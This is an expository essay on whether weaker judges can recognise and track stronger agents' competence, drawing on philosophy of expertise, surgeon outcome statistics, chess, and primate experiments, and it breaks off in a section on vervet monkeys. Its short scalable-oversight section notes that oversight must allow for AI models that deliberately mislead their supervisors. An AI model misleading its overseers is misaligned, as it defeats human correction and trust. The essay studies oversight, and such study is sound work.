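# Can weaker agents recognize and track the competence of much stronger agents?

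## What it takes to judge an agent more capable than oneself

People and some other animals often have to decide how far to trust an agent that can do something they cannot. Patients choose surgeons, jurors weigh the word of forensic chemists, and programmers accept code from AI systems that write it better than they do. In each case a weaker agent, the *judge*, has to assess a stronger agent's *competence*, meaning how reliably the stronger agent succeeds at a stated kind of task. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) finds this problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Biologists and psychologists have since run experiments on it, and AI researchers now face it in practice because they supervise systems that outperform them.

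A patient with a worn-out hip is choosing between two surgeons, though she has never operated on anyone. She wants to know which surgeon is better, whether that will still be true when she has her operation, and whether to follow her chosen surgeon's advice if it seems wrong to her. These questions call for different evidence, even though they sound like one question.

A patient *recognizes* the better of two surgeons by telling which one succeeds more often, and even a crude comparison is enough for that. *Tracking* a surgeon's competence means keeping the assessment accurate as the surgeon learns, ages or takes on a new kind of operation, so the patient needs fresh evidence and some way to give old evidence less weight.

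*Deference* means acting on another agent's answer in place of one's own. Suppose the surgeon's advice is right nine times in ten and the patient's own opinion six times in ten. If she always follows the surgeon, she will be right nine times in ten. To do better, she needs evidence about the case in front of her that helps her pick out some of the cases where the surgeon is wrong and she is right. Knowing who is better on average does not help her find them. *Calibrated deference* means deferring exactly when the other agent is more likely to be right. A judge can fall short of this by accepting the stronger agent's wrong answers (*over-reliance*) or by rejecting its right ones (*under-reliance*).

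### What a weaker judge can go on

A weaker judge has roughly four kinds of evidence: results it can observe, agreement with its own answer, checks that take less effort than solving the task, and social signals such as rank, confidence and endorsement.

Judging an agent by results takes little expertise. Someone who knows no anatomy can notice that one surgeon's patients walk after surgery and another's do not. But there are often too few results to judge by. In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) calculated how often the death rates that Britain's National Health Service publishes for individual surgeons would expose a bad one. For hip replacement, the average surgeon had 48 operations on record, and about 0.4% of patients died within 90 days. Of every 100 surgeons whose true death rate was five times that, the published figures would flag fewer than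 20. A surgeon with a true rate of 2% has roughly a 38% chance of completing 48 operations without a death, compared with about 82% for an average surgeon, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a surgeon is average rather than bad. For thyroid and weight-loss surgery, where deaths are rarer still, even a whole career would probably include too few operations to tell. Harrison and colleagues conclude that a death rate in the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance, and they recommend measuring more frequent outcomes, such as complications or how well patients function afterwards.

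Adding more years of data gives more cases, which makes competence easier to recognize but changes in it harder to track. The medical news outlet Healio (2013) reported on a *Lancet* study whose researchers recommended pooling three or five years of results for specialties with few operations. They also warned that pooling doesn't account for changes in a surgeon's skill and practice. A five-year average may therefore not reflect how good the surgeon is now.

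Laypeople may not be able to judge surgeons' skill by watching them operate. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) showed 149 volunteers five-minute clips of fifteen surgeons performing parts of a prostate removal on a robotic simulator. After each clip, the volunteers said whether they would trust this doctor to perform robotic surgery on them. They said yes to novices, who had never performed a robotic operation, in 248 of 503 ratings (49%) and to surgeons experienced in the operation in 258 of 493 (52%). Two specialists who rated the same clips could tell the novices from the most experienced group, but could not reliably separate either group from the surgeons in between. Laypeople did pick out the best and worst performers in earlier studies, but those studies used simple exercises,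 such as moving pegs, and wider gaps in skill. Fifteen surgeons on a simulator is a small sample, but the result suggests that mainly people with some skill at a complex task can recognize that skill in others.

A judge who has her own answer can check whether the stronger agent gives the same one. People judge by agreement even when it can't help them. In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013), 25 people bet on whether various forecasters, some human and some algorithmic, would correctly predict the next move of a simulated financial asset. Each forecaster had a fixed chance of being right, so only its record of correct predictions was evidence of its ability. According to the model that best fitted their bets, participants learned each forecaster's ability quickly from this record. But they also revised their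 opinion of a forecaster as soon as they heard a prediction, depending on whether they agreed with it, before they knew the outcome. They gave human forecasters, but not algorithms, extra credit for correct predictions they had agreed with.

How much a judge's agreement tells us about an answer depends on how competent the judge is. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, make this point about AI models that grade other models' answers to questions with a single right answer. Without an answer key, a judge can only compare an answer with its own, so it can't grade answers more accurately than it can answer the questions itself. If the judge is guessing, its agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. Matters are worse when the judge and agent make *correlated errors*, the same mistakes on the same questions, because the judge then approves the wrong answers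 it would have given.

Chen and colleagues exempt tasks whose results are easy to check, and there are many of these. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but multiplying them to confirm the answer is quick. A student can check the units of a physics result, or one step of a supplied proof, without being able to produce either, and proof-checking software now verifies whole AI-written proofs that no person had found. The patient has few such checks. She would notice if the surgeon marked the wrong leg, which would let her rule out a careless surgeon but tell her very little about how skilled a careful one is. Passing a check also shows only that the part checked is right, so an answer in the right units can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

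So patients rely on social signals. In *Factors Influencing Patients' Choice of a Joint Replacement Surgeon*, Grayson, Basich and colleagues (2025) asked 50 new patients at an American clinic to rate the importance of thirteen factors from 1 to 5. The institution's reputation rated highest at 4.1, followed by the surgeon's years in practice at 3.8, and insurance coverage and a recommendation from the patient's primary care doctor, both at 3.7. The factors did not include the surgeon's own results, so the survey cannot show how patients would have weighed them. Ninety percent of the patients had been referred. A family doctor may recommend a surgeon after seeing dozens of the surgeon's patients recover, or just because the two went to medical school together, so a referral is only as reliable as the evidence behind it.

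### Goldman's novice and two experts

Goldman sharpens the problem by supposing that two experts contradict each other in front of a novice who has no opinion on the subject, or none she trusts. She cannot do what the philosopher Philip Kitcher describes scientists doing with their peers, which is to grade them against her own views. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks that goes too far, and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

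- the arguments that the two experts give
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Most of what the experts argue is *esoteric* for the novice, meaning she cannot tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But she can see whether each expert answers the other's points. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing the subject.

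Counting how many other experts take each side looks safer than it is. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that two experts each believe it. By Bayes' rule, the novice who learns both facts should multiply her odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The left-hand fraction measures how much the first expert's opinion alone supports $H$, and the right-hand fraction measures how much the other expert's opinion adds. If the other expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one believes, both probabilities on the right equal 1 and the disciple adds nothing. Someone who follows the first expert only now and then also adds nothing, so long as he is as likely to follow when $H$ is false as when it is true. Suppose each expert is three times as likely to believe $H$ if it is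 true as if it is false. If two experts reached their views independently, their agreement multiplies the odds of $H$ by nine, but adding a thousand disciples to one expert leaves the factor at three.

A novice can often find out an expert's interests with little effort, and those interests can matter a good deal. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder to see from outside, and it also makes the number of experts who agree a poor guide to who is right.

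Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about which experts to trust. Even if she can't answer a question herself, she may be able to check an expert's answer later. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will know. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner may not know what would fix it but can tell whether it runs after the repair. An expert who keeps getting such things right, when there were many ways to get them wrong, is probably not guessing. Once the novice has verified a few experts this way, she has grounds for trusting the people they train and the colleagues they vouch for.

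So some novices can choose with reason, if they have seen enough answers come true or can rely on someone who has. Many others cannot. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right, and Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more skeptical. It accepts that novices have little hope of settling the disputed issue themselves, but also questions whether they can reliably reach a better justified judgment by evaluating the experts. The hip-replacement figures give that doubt some support. Death is among the easiest surgical outcomes to observe, but there are too few deaths to rank most surgeons by.

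### Expecting the win without foreseeing the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means for a weak chess player like himself to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than some lesser grandmaster. He can't foresee either player's moves, and for both he would guess the same move, whichever looked best to him. His belief still has content because it lets him predict that the game will end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city can be quite sure where she will end up without knowing which way the car will turn next.

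Uncertainty about a more capable agent's moves differs from plain ignorance. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. A human plays chess against either Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, or a program that picks moves at random, using the probabilities she would assign to Deep Blue's next move. Her predictions for each move are the same for both programs. But when Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, she should expect the game to go worse for her than she had thought, because Deep Blue has probably seen something she missed. When the random program plays such a move, she should expect to win sooner.

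The visitor's confidence depends on knowing both that her friend wants her to catch the flight and that he can get her there. If she knew only that he could, she would have no idea where the car was going.

Yudkowsky also makes a more pessimistic claim in *The Level Above Mine* (2008), that "you can't discriminate between levels too far above your own". His evidence is an anecdote about someone who told him in earnest that he was really bright and "ought to go to college". He suggests that everything more than about one standard deviation above the judge may blur together, but calls the figure a "wild guess". His essay *Above-Average AI Scientists* repeats the claim without adding a measurement.

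Weak judges may struggle to tell much stronger agents apart because they mark others against their own answers. A good agent and a superb one both get right everything such a judge can mark, and differ only on the questions where she cannot tell who is right. If this is the mechanism, the difficulty should affect judgments based on watching someone perform far more than judgments based on results. The Kasparov example fits this, since Yudkowsky could not tell the two players apart by their moves but could easily do so by who won. Chess ratings such as Elo use only wins, draws and losses. To judge by results, a weak judge needs someone to hold a contest with a score she can understand. Such contests exist in chess but not in surgery.

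### Supervising AI systems

AI researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of overseeing AI systems that may be better than people at "most skills relevant to the task at hand". Developers train AI models partly on human judgments of which outputs are good, and those judgments become unreliable once people can no longer tell. Some proposed remedies have one AI system argue against another in front of a human judge, and others break a hard evaluation into pieces that people can manage. Because a remedy can't be scored on a task where nobody knows the right answer, Bowman and colleagues build on *sandwiching*, a design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed. Experimenters pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable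 than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the specialists grade the results at the end. The design also has to allow for models that deliberately mislead their supervisors, so a supervisor cannot assume that the model shares her goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work that estimates how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between model and overseer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI lab using these protocols in production.

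### Why animals bear on the question

Monkeys and dogs also live among individuals more skilled than themselves, but they have no language and cannot build tests or institutions. They therefore cannot use arguments, the stated opinions of other experts or credentials, which are three of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. They can still use a track record, but only the part they have seen and remember. If an animal can still pick out a skilled partner, then observed results can be enough to identify one without language, tests or institutions. Where animals fail, the failure may show what language and testing contribute, although the comparison is loose because species differ in many other ways.

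The same lack of language makes the evidence harder to interpret, because researchers cannot ask a monkey what it thinks of another monkey's abilities and can only watch how it behaves. A monkey that stays close to a good food-finder may have noticed the other's skill, or only that food turns up near it.

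## Monkey groups in which one member can produce food

Several research teams have trained one monkey in a group to produce food that the others can share, then watched how the others treat that monkey. The aim is to tell a response to skill from a response to food. The teams mostly count grooming, which is picking through another monkey's fur. Grooming takes time that the groomer could spend feeding or watching for predators, and monkeys trade it for support in fights or a place near food. If a monkey suddenly receives more grooming, the others have probably begun to value it more.

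In *Group Responses To Specially Skilled Individuals in a Macaca Fascicularis Group*, Eduard Stammbach (1988) first made sure that every member of a colony of long-tailed macaques could get food by pulling a single lever. Then, working with subgroups, he trained eight low-ranking monkeys, one at a time, as specialists on a harder machine, which gave food only if the monkey pulled three levers in the right order. The others already knew that levers could produce food, so a specialist's advantage was knowing the sequence.

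Each trial had two parts. In the food phase, the machine worked, and Stammbach recorded how the others behaved toward the specialist. In the social phase, the machine stayed off, and he recorded how the monkeys interacted.

Only the specialist could work the machine, but high-ranking monkeys at first chased it away from the food site. Over the trials they held back more, and the specialist soon let them sit nearby. Some of the other monkeys started to follow the specialist toward the levers, or ran ahead to get there first. In the social phase they groomed the specialist more and stayed close to it, even though the machine gave no food then.

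Only 7 of the 55 relationships between a specialist and another monkey showed all the changes that Stammbach had predicted. Where grooming or closeness did change, it mostly rose with the amount of food the other monkey had got through the specialist. He concluded that at least some of the monkeys had become aware of the specialists' skills. The count of seven may understate how many did, because the standard was strict and a monkey that knows who works the machine may have no reason to groom the specialist, for example if its rank already gets it a share of the food.

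Running ahead is the behavior that most suggests the monkeys recognized the specialist's ability, because the monkey anticipated what the specialist would do. But the monkeys may have learned only that food follows when this particular animal heads for the machine, just as a dog can learn that a walk follows when its owner picks up the leash without judging the owner's abilities.

Holding back has an even simpler explanation, since a monkey can learn that food comes if it waits at a distance without having to credit anyone with a skill. Fruteau, van Damme and Noë (2013), in *Vervet monkey solve a multi-player 'forbidden-circle' game by queuing to learn restraint*, trained a low-ranking female in each of three groups of vervets, an African monkey, to open a container of food. She would open it only when every monkey that outranked her stayed far enough away. A later study of a similar problem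 in parrots, *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, gives that distance as roughly ten meters and the number of higher-ranking monkeys in the three groups as three, five and eight. The high-ranking vervets learned one at a time, from the top of the hierarchy down, to stay back. They learned by trial and error, and Fruteau and her co-authors saw no sign that they copied or policed one another.

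### Grooming as a price

An earlier experiment with the same kind of container changed a provider's usefulness without changing her ability. In *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009) studied two wild vervet groups in a South African reserve. They let one low-ranking female in each group provide food for the whole group, and measured grooming in the hour afterward. According to the science journalist Ed Yong's *Monkeynomics* (2009), the container held five pieces of apple that the monkeys could see but not reach, and when the trained female touched the lid, a researcher released it by remote control. Before the experiment, each female had spent far more time grooming others than they spent grooming her, but the balance reversed once she could open the container.

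The researchers then added a second container, split the apple between the two, and trained another low-ranking female to open the new one. This second provider began to receive more grooming, and the first lost some of her gains. In *Vervet monkeys*, a web page about the project, co-author Noë reports that the first provider's ratio of grooming received to grooming given fell about halfway back to its starting level.

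The first female could still open her container as well as before, but less food depended on her, and she received less grooming. This drop doesn't show that the vervets were unaware of what she could do. When a second plumber sets up in a small town, the first may have to lower his prices, even though nobody thinks he has become worse at plumbing. Similarly, the amount of grooming a vervet receives depends on how many others offer the same service as well as on how good the service is.

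A provider can receive more aggression as well as more favors. Blersch, Vandeleest and colleagues (2024), in *What you have, not who you know*, trained one middle-ranking female in a group of 169 rhesus macaques in California to open a feeder once a day. Over the four weeks she did this, observers saw others groom her 22 times, up from 12 in the previous four weeks, and she groomed others less. They also recorded 36 acts of aggression against her, up from 10, and more of it came from monkeys that outranked her. Her rank did not change. Higher-ranking animals may have been reasserting their rank over her, or just competing for food near the feeder.

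Blersch and colleagues think her groomers were building a longer-term bond with an animal that had gained power. The groomers were probably not trying to get the feeder opened, because she could open it only when staff gave her a signal. Only 2 of the 22 grooming bouts fell within an hour of an opening. The bonding explanation is plausible, but Blersch and colleagues studied only one provider and did not observe the group after the feeder was removed.

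### The baboon experiment

The increase in grooming while the food lasts has two possible explanations. In an *outcome-based response*, animals treat the provider differently because of the benefits it currently brings, which requires only that they associate it with food, not that they attribute a skill to it. In a *competence-based inference*, they attribute a lasting skill to the provider and expect that skill to show in new situations. This is much closer to what a patient does when she decides that a surgeon is good.

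In *Increased female competition for males with enhanced foraging skills in Guinea baboons*, O'Hearn, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by watching what happened after the food stopped. Guinea baboons live in small *units*, each with one breeding male, one or more females and their young. Several units make up a *party*, whose males form lasting bonds with one another. The researchers studied one group at Nuremberg Zoo and two wild parties in Senegal, and made one adult male in each the specialist.

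The specialist pulled a lever on a food box, and peanuts came out for him and for anyone nearby. The researchers could lock the lever, so no other baboon ever succeeded, including four males they had trained on it but not chosen. In the wild, each of the first nine pulls released about 100 grams of peanuts and the tenth released another 1.3 kilograms, far more than the specialist could keep for himself. The experiment had three phases: before the box appeared, while it was presented daily, and after it was removed. At the zoo, each phase lasted ten working days. In the wild, the first and last phases lasted twelve days each and the middle one fifteen. Observers recorded the specialist's social life away from the box, so they weren't just measuring competition for peanuts.

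In the researchers' statistical model, an extra hour of eating from the box raised the share of time that a female in the specialist's own unit spent grooming him from 1.6% to 17.7%. In the two wild parties, where the team also counted fights, a similar increase in eating went with nearly four times as many fights that these females started near him, most often against each other. Within two weeks of the box's removal, both behaviors had returned to their original levels. Baboons that ate more from the box did not spend more time grooming others in general, so being full and idle doesn't explain the extra grooming of the specialist.

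The males of the wider party also ate a lot. In two of the three groups, one of them ate for longer than any female in the specialist's unit. Yet they approached the specialist no more often than before, and he gained no new grooming partners of either sex. O'Hearn and colleagues suggest that these males already had a secure place beside him through their existing bonds. If so, we can't tell from their behavior whether they had noticed which baboon worked the box, because a male who knew would have had no reason to act differently if he could already eat next to the specialist without doing anything in return.

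The grooming result is less certain than a tenfold change suggests. One or two females in each unit did much more of the eating, grooming and fighting than the rest, and they were mainly responsible for the effect. One of the reported statistics must also be wrong. O'Hearn and colleagues give a p-value of 0.019 for the overall test, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 2% of the time. But the test statistic printed beside it, 5.43 with two degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of 0.066, which misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. The statistics for aggression are consistent with each other, with a p-value of 0.022, and aggression rose and fell in the same way.

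### What the after-phase can and cannot separate

If females had come to see the specialist as a skilled male, they should have kept grooming him in the after-phase, because he would still have been skilled once the box was gone. If they saw him only as a source of peanuts, the association should have faded when the peanuts stopped. It did fade, so O'Hearn and colleagues favor the outcome-based account. They also point out that the females who ate most changed most, whereas a baboon that infers skill could do so just by watching.

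But most people stop calling the plumber once the leak has stopped, and they do not thereby lower their opinion of him. Dropping a partner whose skill has no present use is sensible, especially when keeping him costs hours of grooming. O'Hearn and colleagues concede the point for one kind of competence-based inference. They distinguish three:

- a narrow inference, that the male is good at this box
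- a global one, that he is good at everything
- a flexible one, that he is good at related tasks, such as other ways of getting food

A female who had made the narrow inference would have had no reason to keep grooming him without the box, so we can't use the after-phase to distinguish her from a female who had made no inference. Broader inferences would have given her a reason to continue, because baboons look for food every day and a male who was generally good at finding it would have stayed useful. O'Hearn and colleagues say that their results clearly refute the global inference.

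That is a little too strong. For two weeks after the box was removed, the females could watch the specialist forage, and he presumably found no more food than he had before the experiment. A female who had concluded that he was a good forager in general should have started to doubt it. She would then have been tracking his competence well, but to an observer, a prompt revision and a fading association would look much the same. A few days of high grooming followed by a slow decline might have distinguished them, but so few females drove the effect that the shape of the decline is weak evidence.

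The dose effect is also hard to interpret. The females who ate most were also the male's closest companions, so being his favorite may have led to both more peanuts and more grooming. A female who had watched him succeed but could not get near the food would have had little to gain by grooming him, even if she recognized his skill.

A further difficulty on the outcome-based side is that a learned response can fade without the animal forgetting what it learned. Psychologists call this fading *extinction*, and *The computational nature of memory modification* says it is widely accepted that extinction is not forgetting. An extinguished response can come back after a delay, after a single new reward, or when the animal returns to the place where it learned. *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* likewise treats the original learning as still in place after extinction, and says that whether it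 shows depends on the current context. So even if the female baboons had learned only to associate the male with peanuts, they probably still had that association when they stopped grooming him.

A female with a dormant association and a female with a narrow belief about the box would both ignore the male while the box was away, and both would probably return to him if it came back, so bringing back the same box would not distinguish the two accounts. A more useful test would present an unfamiliar device that works on similar principles but looks quite different, and record which male the females gathered around before any food came out. If they went to the old specialist, they would be expecting his skill to carry over. That test would still miss a purely narrow inference, which may be impossible to distinguish from an association by observing grooming. O'Hearn and colleagues contrast their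 baboons with chimpanzees, whose choices of partner in an earlier experiment fitted a narrow inference.

A lasting response is not conclusive evidence that animals recognize skill either. Princeton University's *Lessons from lemurs* (2018) describes an experiment in which ring-tailed lemurs learned to open a drawer containing a single grape, so that the lemur who opened it would usually eat the grape and leave little for onlookers. Lemurs that others often watched doing this received more grooming than before, without giving more themselves, and this continued after the researchers took the drawer away. This grooming is better evidence of some recognition of skill than grooming in return for shared peanuts. But grooming relationships could also continue out of habit, and being watched often for a while may have been enough to start them.

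Stammbach's macaques went on grooming the specialist during the social phase, when the machine was switched off. This is compatible with the baboon result, because the social phase came within each trial of a continuing series and the specialist was likely to produce food again soon. It is best compared with the weeks of daily presentations to the baboons, when females groomed the male more even at times of day when the box was not out. The social phase does not show what happens after the food stops for good. In both species, animals that gained more food tended to change their behavior more.

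### Males that catch meat

In ordinary baboon life, differences in skill are smaller and successes rarer than when a box releases peanuts every morning. *Meat Acquisition Skill and Male Reproductive Success in Guinea Baboons* (O'Hearn, Dal Pesco and colleagues, 2026) looked for a natural counterpart in the Senegalese population. Guinea baboons sometimes catch young antelopes, which are too big for one baboon to eat, and others get some of the meat. Females choose their males freely. If they judge males as providers, males who often obtain meat and let females have some should attract more females and keep them longer.

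Across nine years and 109 recorded meat-eating events, males who more often caught prey or got hold of a carcass did not have more females in their units, and females did not stay longer with males who had passed them more meat. A male's age mattered much more, and males in their prime had the largest units.

One likely reason is that the females had little evidence to judge by. The researchers recorded about one event a month across the whole population, though the baboons must have seen some that the researchers missed. Of 236 male-female pairs, only 28 had even one recorded transfer of meat from the male to the female. As with surgeons whose patients rarely die, there may be too few events to rank anyone by. The females also had other sources of meat. About 41% of the meat transfers they received did not trace back to their own male, and females made 7 of the 64 catches with an identified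 hunter.

Choosing a mate is also a much bigger decision than choosing whom to groom. A female may have a fair idea of which males get meat and still care more about protection, or about which other females she would have to live with. In the field study, skill at getting meat had no detectable effect on mate choice, but this doesn't tell us whether females notice the skill. If the ability to judge others' foraging plays no part in choosing mates, one possibility O'Hearn and colleagues suggest is that it helps baboons choose whom to learn from.

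## How chimpanzees choose partners and whom primates copy

Monkeys groom one another for many reasons, so grooming is a poor guide to how they judge each other's skills. Choosing a partner for a task and choosing whom to copy depend more directly on skill. An animal that needs help does better with a partner who can do its share, and an animal learning a new technique does better if it copies one that has mastered it.

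### Choosing a partner for a two-animal job

In an experiment published in 2006, researchers at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda tested how chimpanzees choose partners. They placed a board with two dishes of food outside a testing room, out of reach. A rope ran through metal loops on the board, and both ends lay inside the room. If a chimpanzee or a pair pulled both ends together, the board slid within reach. Pulling only one end drew the rope out of the loops and left the food out of reach.

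The researchers first checked whether chimpanzees know when they need help. A second chimpanzee waited in an adjoining room, and only the chimpanzee in the testing room could let it in, by removing a wooden peg that held the sliding door shut. In some trials the ends of the rope lay 55 centimeters apart, so one animal could pull both. In others they lay 3 meters apart, so the task took two animals. By their second session, the chimpanzees opened the door in 97% of the trials that needed two animals and in 30% of those that needed only one.

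In the next experiment, six chimpanzees could choose in each trial which of two partners to release from behind separate doors. The researchers had picked these partners because one had been much more successful than the other at pulling in food with various partners. None of the six had worked with either one on this task. They had six trials in an introductory session and six more on a later day. Attempts failed when the partner pulled too early or never came into the room, which happened more often with the less successful partner.

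In the introductory session the chimpanzees showed no preference, although five of the six released the poorer partner first. On the later day five of the six released the better partner first, and the six together chose him in 30 of the 34 trials in which they released anyone. The better partner also sat in front of his door and shook it more often than the poorer one did, which may have drawn attention to him. But he did so equally in both sessions, so this doesn't explain why the choices changed.

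### Win-stay, lose-shift

A chimpanzee could choose this well by keeping the same partner after a success and switching after a failure, a simple rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*. About 74% of the chimpanzees' choices fitted the rule.

Suppose the better partner succeeds with probability $p$ and the poorer one with probability $q$. A chimpanzee that always follows the rule leaves the better partner with probability $1-p$ and the poorer one with probability $1-q$. In the long run it must switch equally often in each direction, so the share of trials in which it chooses the better partner is

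$$\frac{1-q}{(1-p)+(1-q)}$$

If the better partner succeeds nine times in ten and the poorer one three times in ten, this comes to 0.7/0.8, or about 88%, which is close to the chimpanzees' 30 choices out of 34. The two success rates are invented, but the example shows that an animal can choose well by remembering only the last trial, without judging either partner's ability.

The real chimpanzees did not always follow the rule, which is a small sign that they remembered more. An animal that followed the rule on a random three-quarters of trials and did the opposite on the rest would, in the long run, choose the better partner at most three-quarters of the time, even if that partner never failed and the other always did. The chimpanzees exceeded that rate on the later day, perhaps because they kept something like a running average of each partner's results. But 34 choices is a small sample,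 and they may just have followed the rule more closely by then.

A chimpanzee could recognize the better partner, and track him if he got worse, by keeping a running average of how often food arrived with each partner. It wouldn't need to attribute skill to him. The researchers suggest that the chimpanzees may have blamed the poorer partner for the failures. One could test this by making a trial with the better partner fail for another reason, such as a snapped rope. A chimpanzee that judged its partners by skill should then keep the better one, while a chimpanzee following win-stay, lose-shift should switch.

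### Choosing after watching

*Domain-specific inferences about conspecifics' skills by chimpanzees* (2024) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees saw some potential partners succeed at a task and others fail, then had to recruit one of them for a similar task. When the new task was cooperative, they preferred the partners they had seen succeed, without first having to learn from joint attempts.

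This is better evidence of a competence-based inference than anything in the Ngamba Island experiment, because the chimpanzees applied what they had seen to a related task. It resembles what O'Hearn and colleagues call a flexible inference, which they did not find in baboons.

The researchers also ran a competitive version, in which a chimpanzee did better by recruiting an opponent who was bad at the task. The chimpanzees did not use what they had seen, and came to prefer the unsuccessful animal only after competing and experiencing the consequences. The researchers suggest that competition may be harder to think about. That would be somewhat surprising, since *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment* says that chimpanzees generally do better in competitive experiments than in cooperative ones. An exception is *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the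 visibility of their actions*, in which apes had to choose whether a partner could see what they were doing and did particularly well when the partner was a cooperator.

A simpler explanation is that chimpanzees are drawn to animals they have seen succeed. This attraction would lead them to the right teammate but would not help them find a weak opponent, and might even lead them to a strong one. A chimpanzee that believed another was good at such tasks could use that belief to choose both teammates and opponents. The cooperative result therefore shows that chimpanzees can use another's record even when they have not benefited from it, but the competitive result leaves it doubtful that they had formed a belief about skill.

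Even a chimpanzee that knows who is skilled may choose someone else. In *Ape duos and trios*, Suchak and colleagues (2014) gave a group of eleven chimpanzees access to a tray that two or three of them had to pull in together. The group succeeded 3,565 times without any training. Chimpanzees preferred to approach the tray when relatives or animals of similar rank were there, and these were the companions most likely to tolerate them near food. According to a reviewer's comments in PeerJ's *Review History*, a draft of the paper stated that the chimpanzees "were not choosing the most successful partners available", but the reviewer complained that the draft did not show the supporting results. Preferring tolerant companions makes sense either way, because a skilled partner who takes all the food is worse than a mediocre one who shares it. On Ngamba Island, each chimpanzee had succeeded at least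 once with one of only two partners, and the food came in two separate dishes, so skill could matter more.

### Copying a model

Copying another animal's technique is a form of deference, and it can give an animal a skill it failed to discover alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, researchers left two groups of chimpanzees with a puzzle box for three months, and none of them worked out how to open it. The researchers then trained one member of each group to open it. Over the next three months, 14 of the 66 chimpanzees learned to open the box, according to the University of St Andrews' *Do as I do*.

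Because each group had only one skilled animal, the others did not have to choose between experts. Usually an animal can watch several others, and researchers want to know whether it picks the most skilled or goes by something easier to see, such as rank. Horner, Proctor and colleagues (2010), in *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*, gave two captive groups such a choice. In each group they trained two females to exchange plastic tokens for food. One put her tokens into a spotted container, and the other put hers into a striped container ten meters away. The researchers reversed the pairing of female and container in the second group to control for any preference for one container.

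The first female in each group was older, held one of the highest ranks, and had successfully introduced new behaviors to the group before. The second was younger, ranked near the bottom, and had no such record. Over ten days, both gave the same number of demonstrations for the same reward. When the other chimpanzees got tokens, they put significantly more of them into the container that the older, higher-ranking female had used. They had sat equally close to both females during the demonstrations, so they hadn't had a better view of one than the other.

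Horner and her co-authors call this preference *prestige*, but say they cannot tell whether the older female's age, her rank, or her record of introducing new behaviors produced it. Her record is evidence of skill, but the others may have been responding to her age or rank instead. The two females were equally good at the demonstrated task, so if the others copied the older one because they thought her more competent, they were relying on her past.

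Kendal, Hopper and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees copy dominant and knowledgeable individuals*, came closer to separating knowledge from rank by training mid-ranking females. Their box released a grape when a chimpanzee pushed a small door either left or right. Two of their four groups had a trained female, and for two days only she could use the box. The other two groups started without one. Each group settled largely on one direction. The groups with a trained female settled on hers, and the others settled on the direction the first successful chimpanzee had used.

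Chimpanzees that had not yet opened the box watched higher-ranked animals more than animals of their own rank. They also watched the trained females more than animals of their own rank or below, and probably more than animals that outranked them, though the researchers' model left about a 10% chance that there was no such difference. So being known to work the box attracted attention that rank alone could not explain. However, only two trained females took part, and any chimpanzee that pushed the door got a grape, so watching those females in particular did not teach a better technique. During the two days when only the trained females used the box, the others may have learned to expect food when one of them approached it. Those two days gave the others a track record to go on, but they also gave them enough experience to form a simple association between the females and food.

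Kendal and colleagues could not tell whether the animals that were watched most were also copied most. Nearly all the animals in a group pushed the door the same way, so watchers rarely saw animals of different rank use different methods.

### Two experiments on wild vervets

Vervets provide a clearer contrast between rank and skill, because two experiments on the same South African population came to different conclusions. In the first, *Field experiments with wild primates reveal no consistent dominance-based bias* (2018), Botting, Whiten and colleagues held skill constant and varied rank. In each of three groups, they trained the top-ranked female to open a box one way and a lower-ranked female to open it another, equally fast way. Each female gave 100 demonstrations.

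The group members watched the two females about equally, seeing an average of 5.0 demonstrations by the top female and 4.8 by the other. Of the 33 monkeys that later opened a box, no significant majority started with the top female's method. High-ranking females matched her method more than low-ranking females did, but vervet sisters tend to have adjacent ranks, so the high-ranking females may have been copying a relative.

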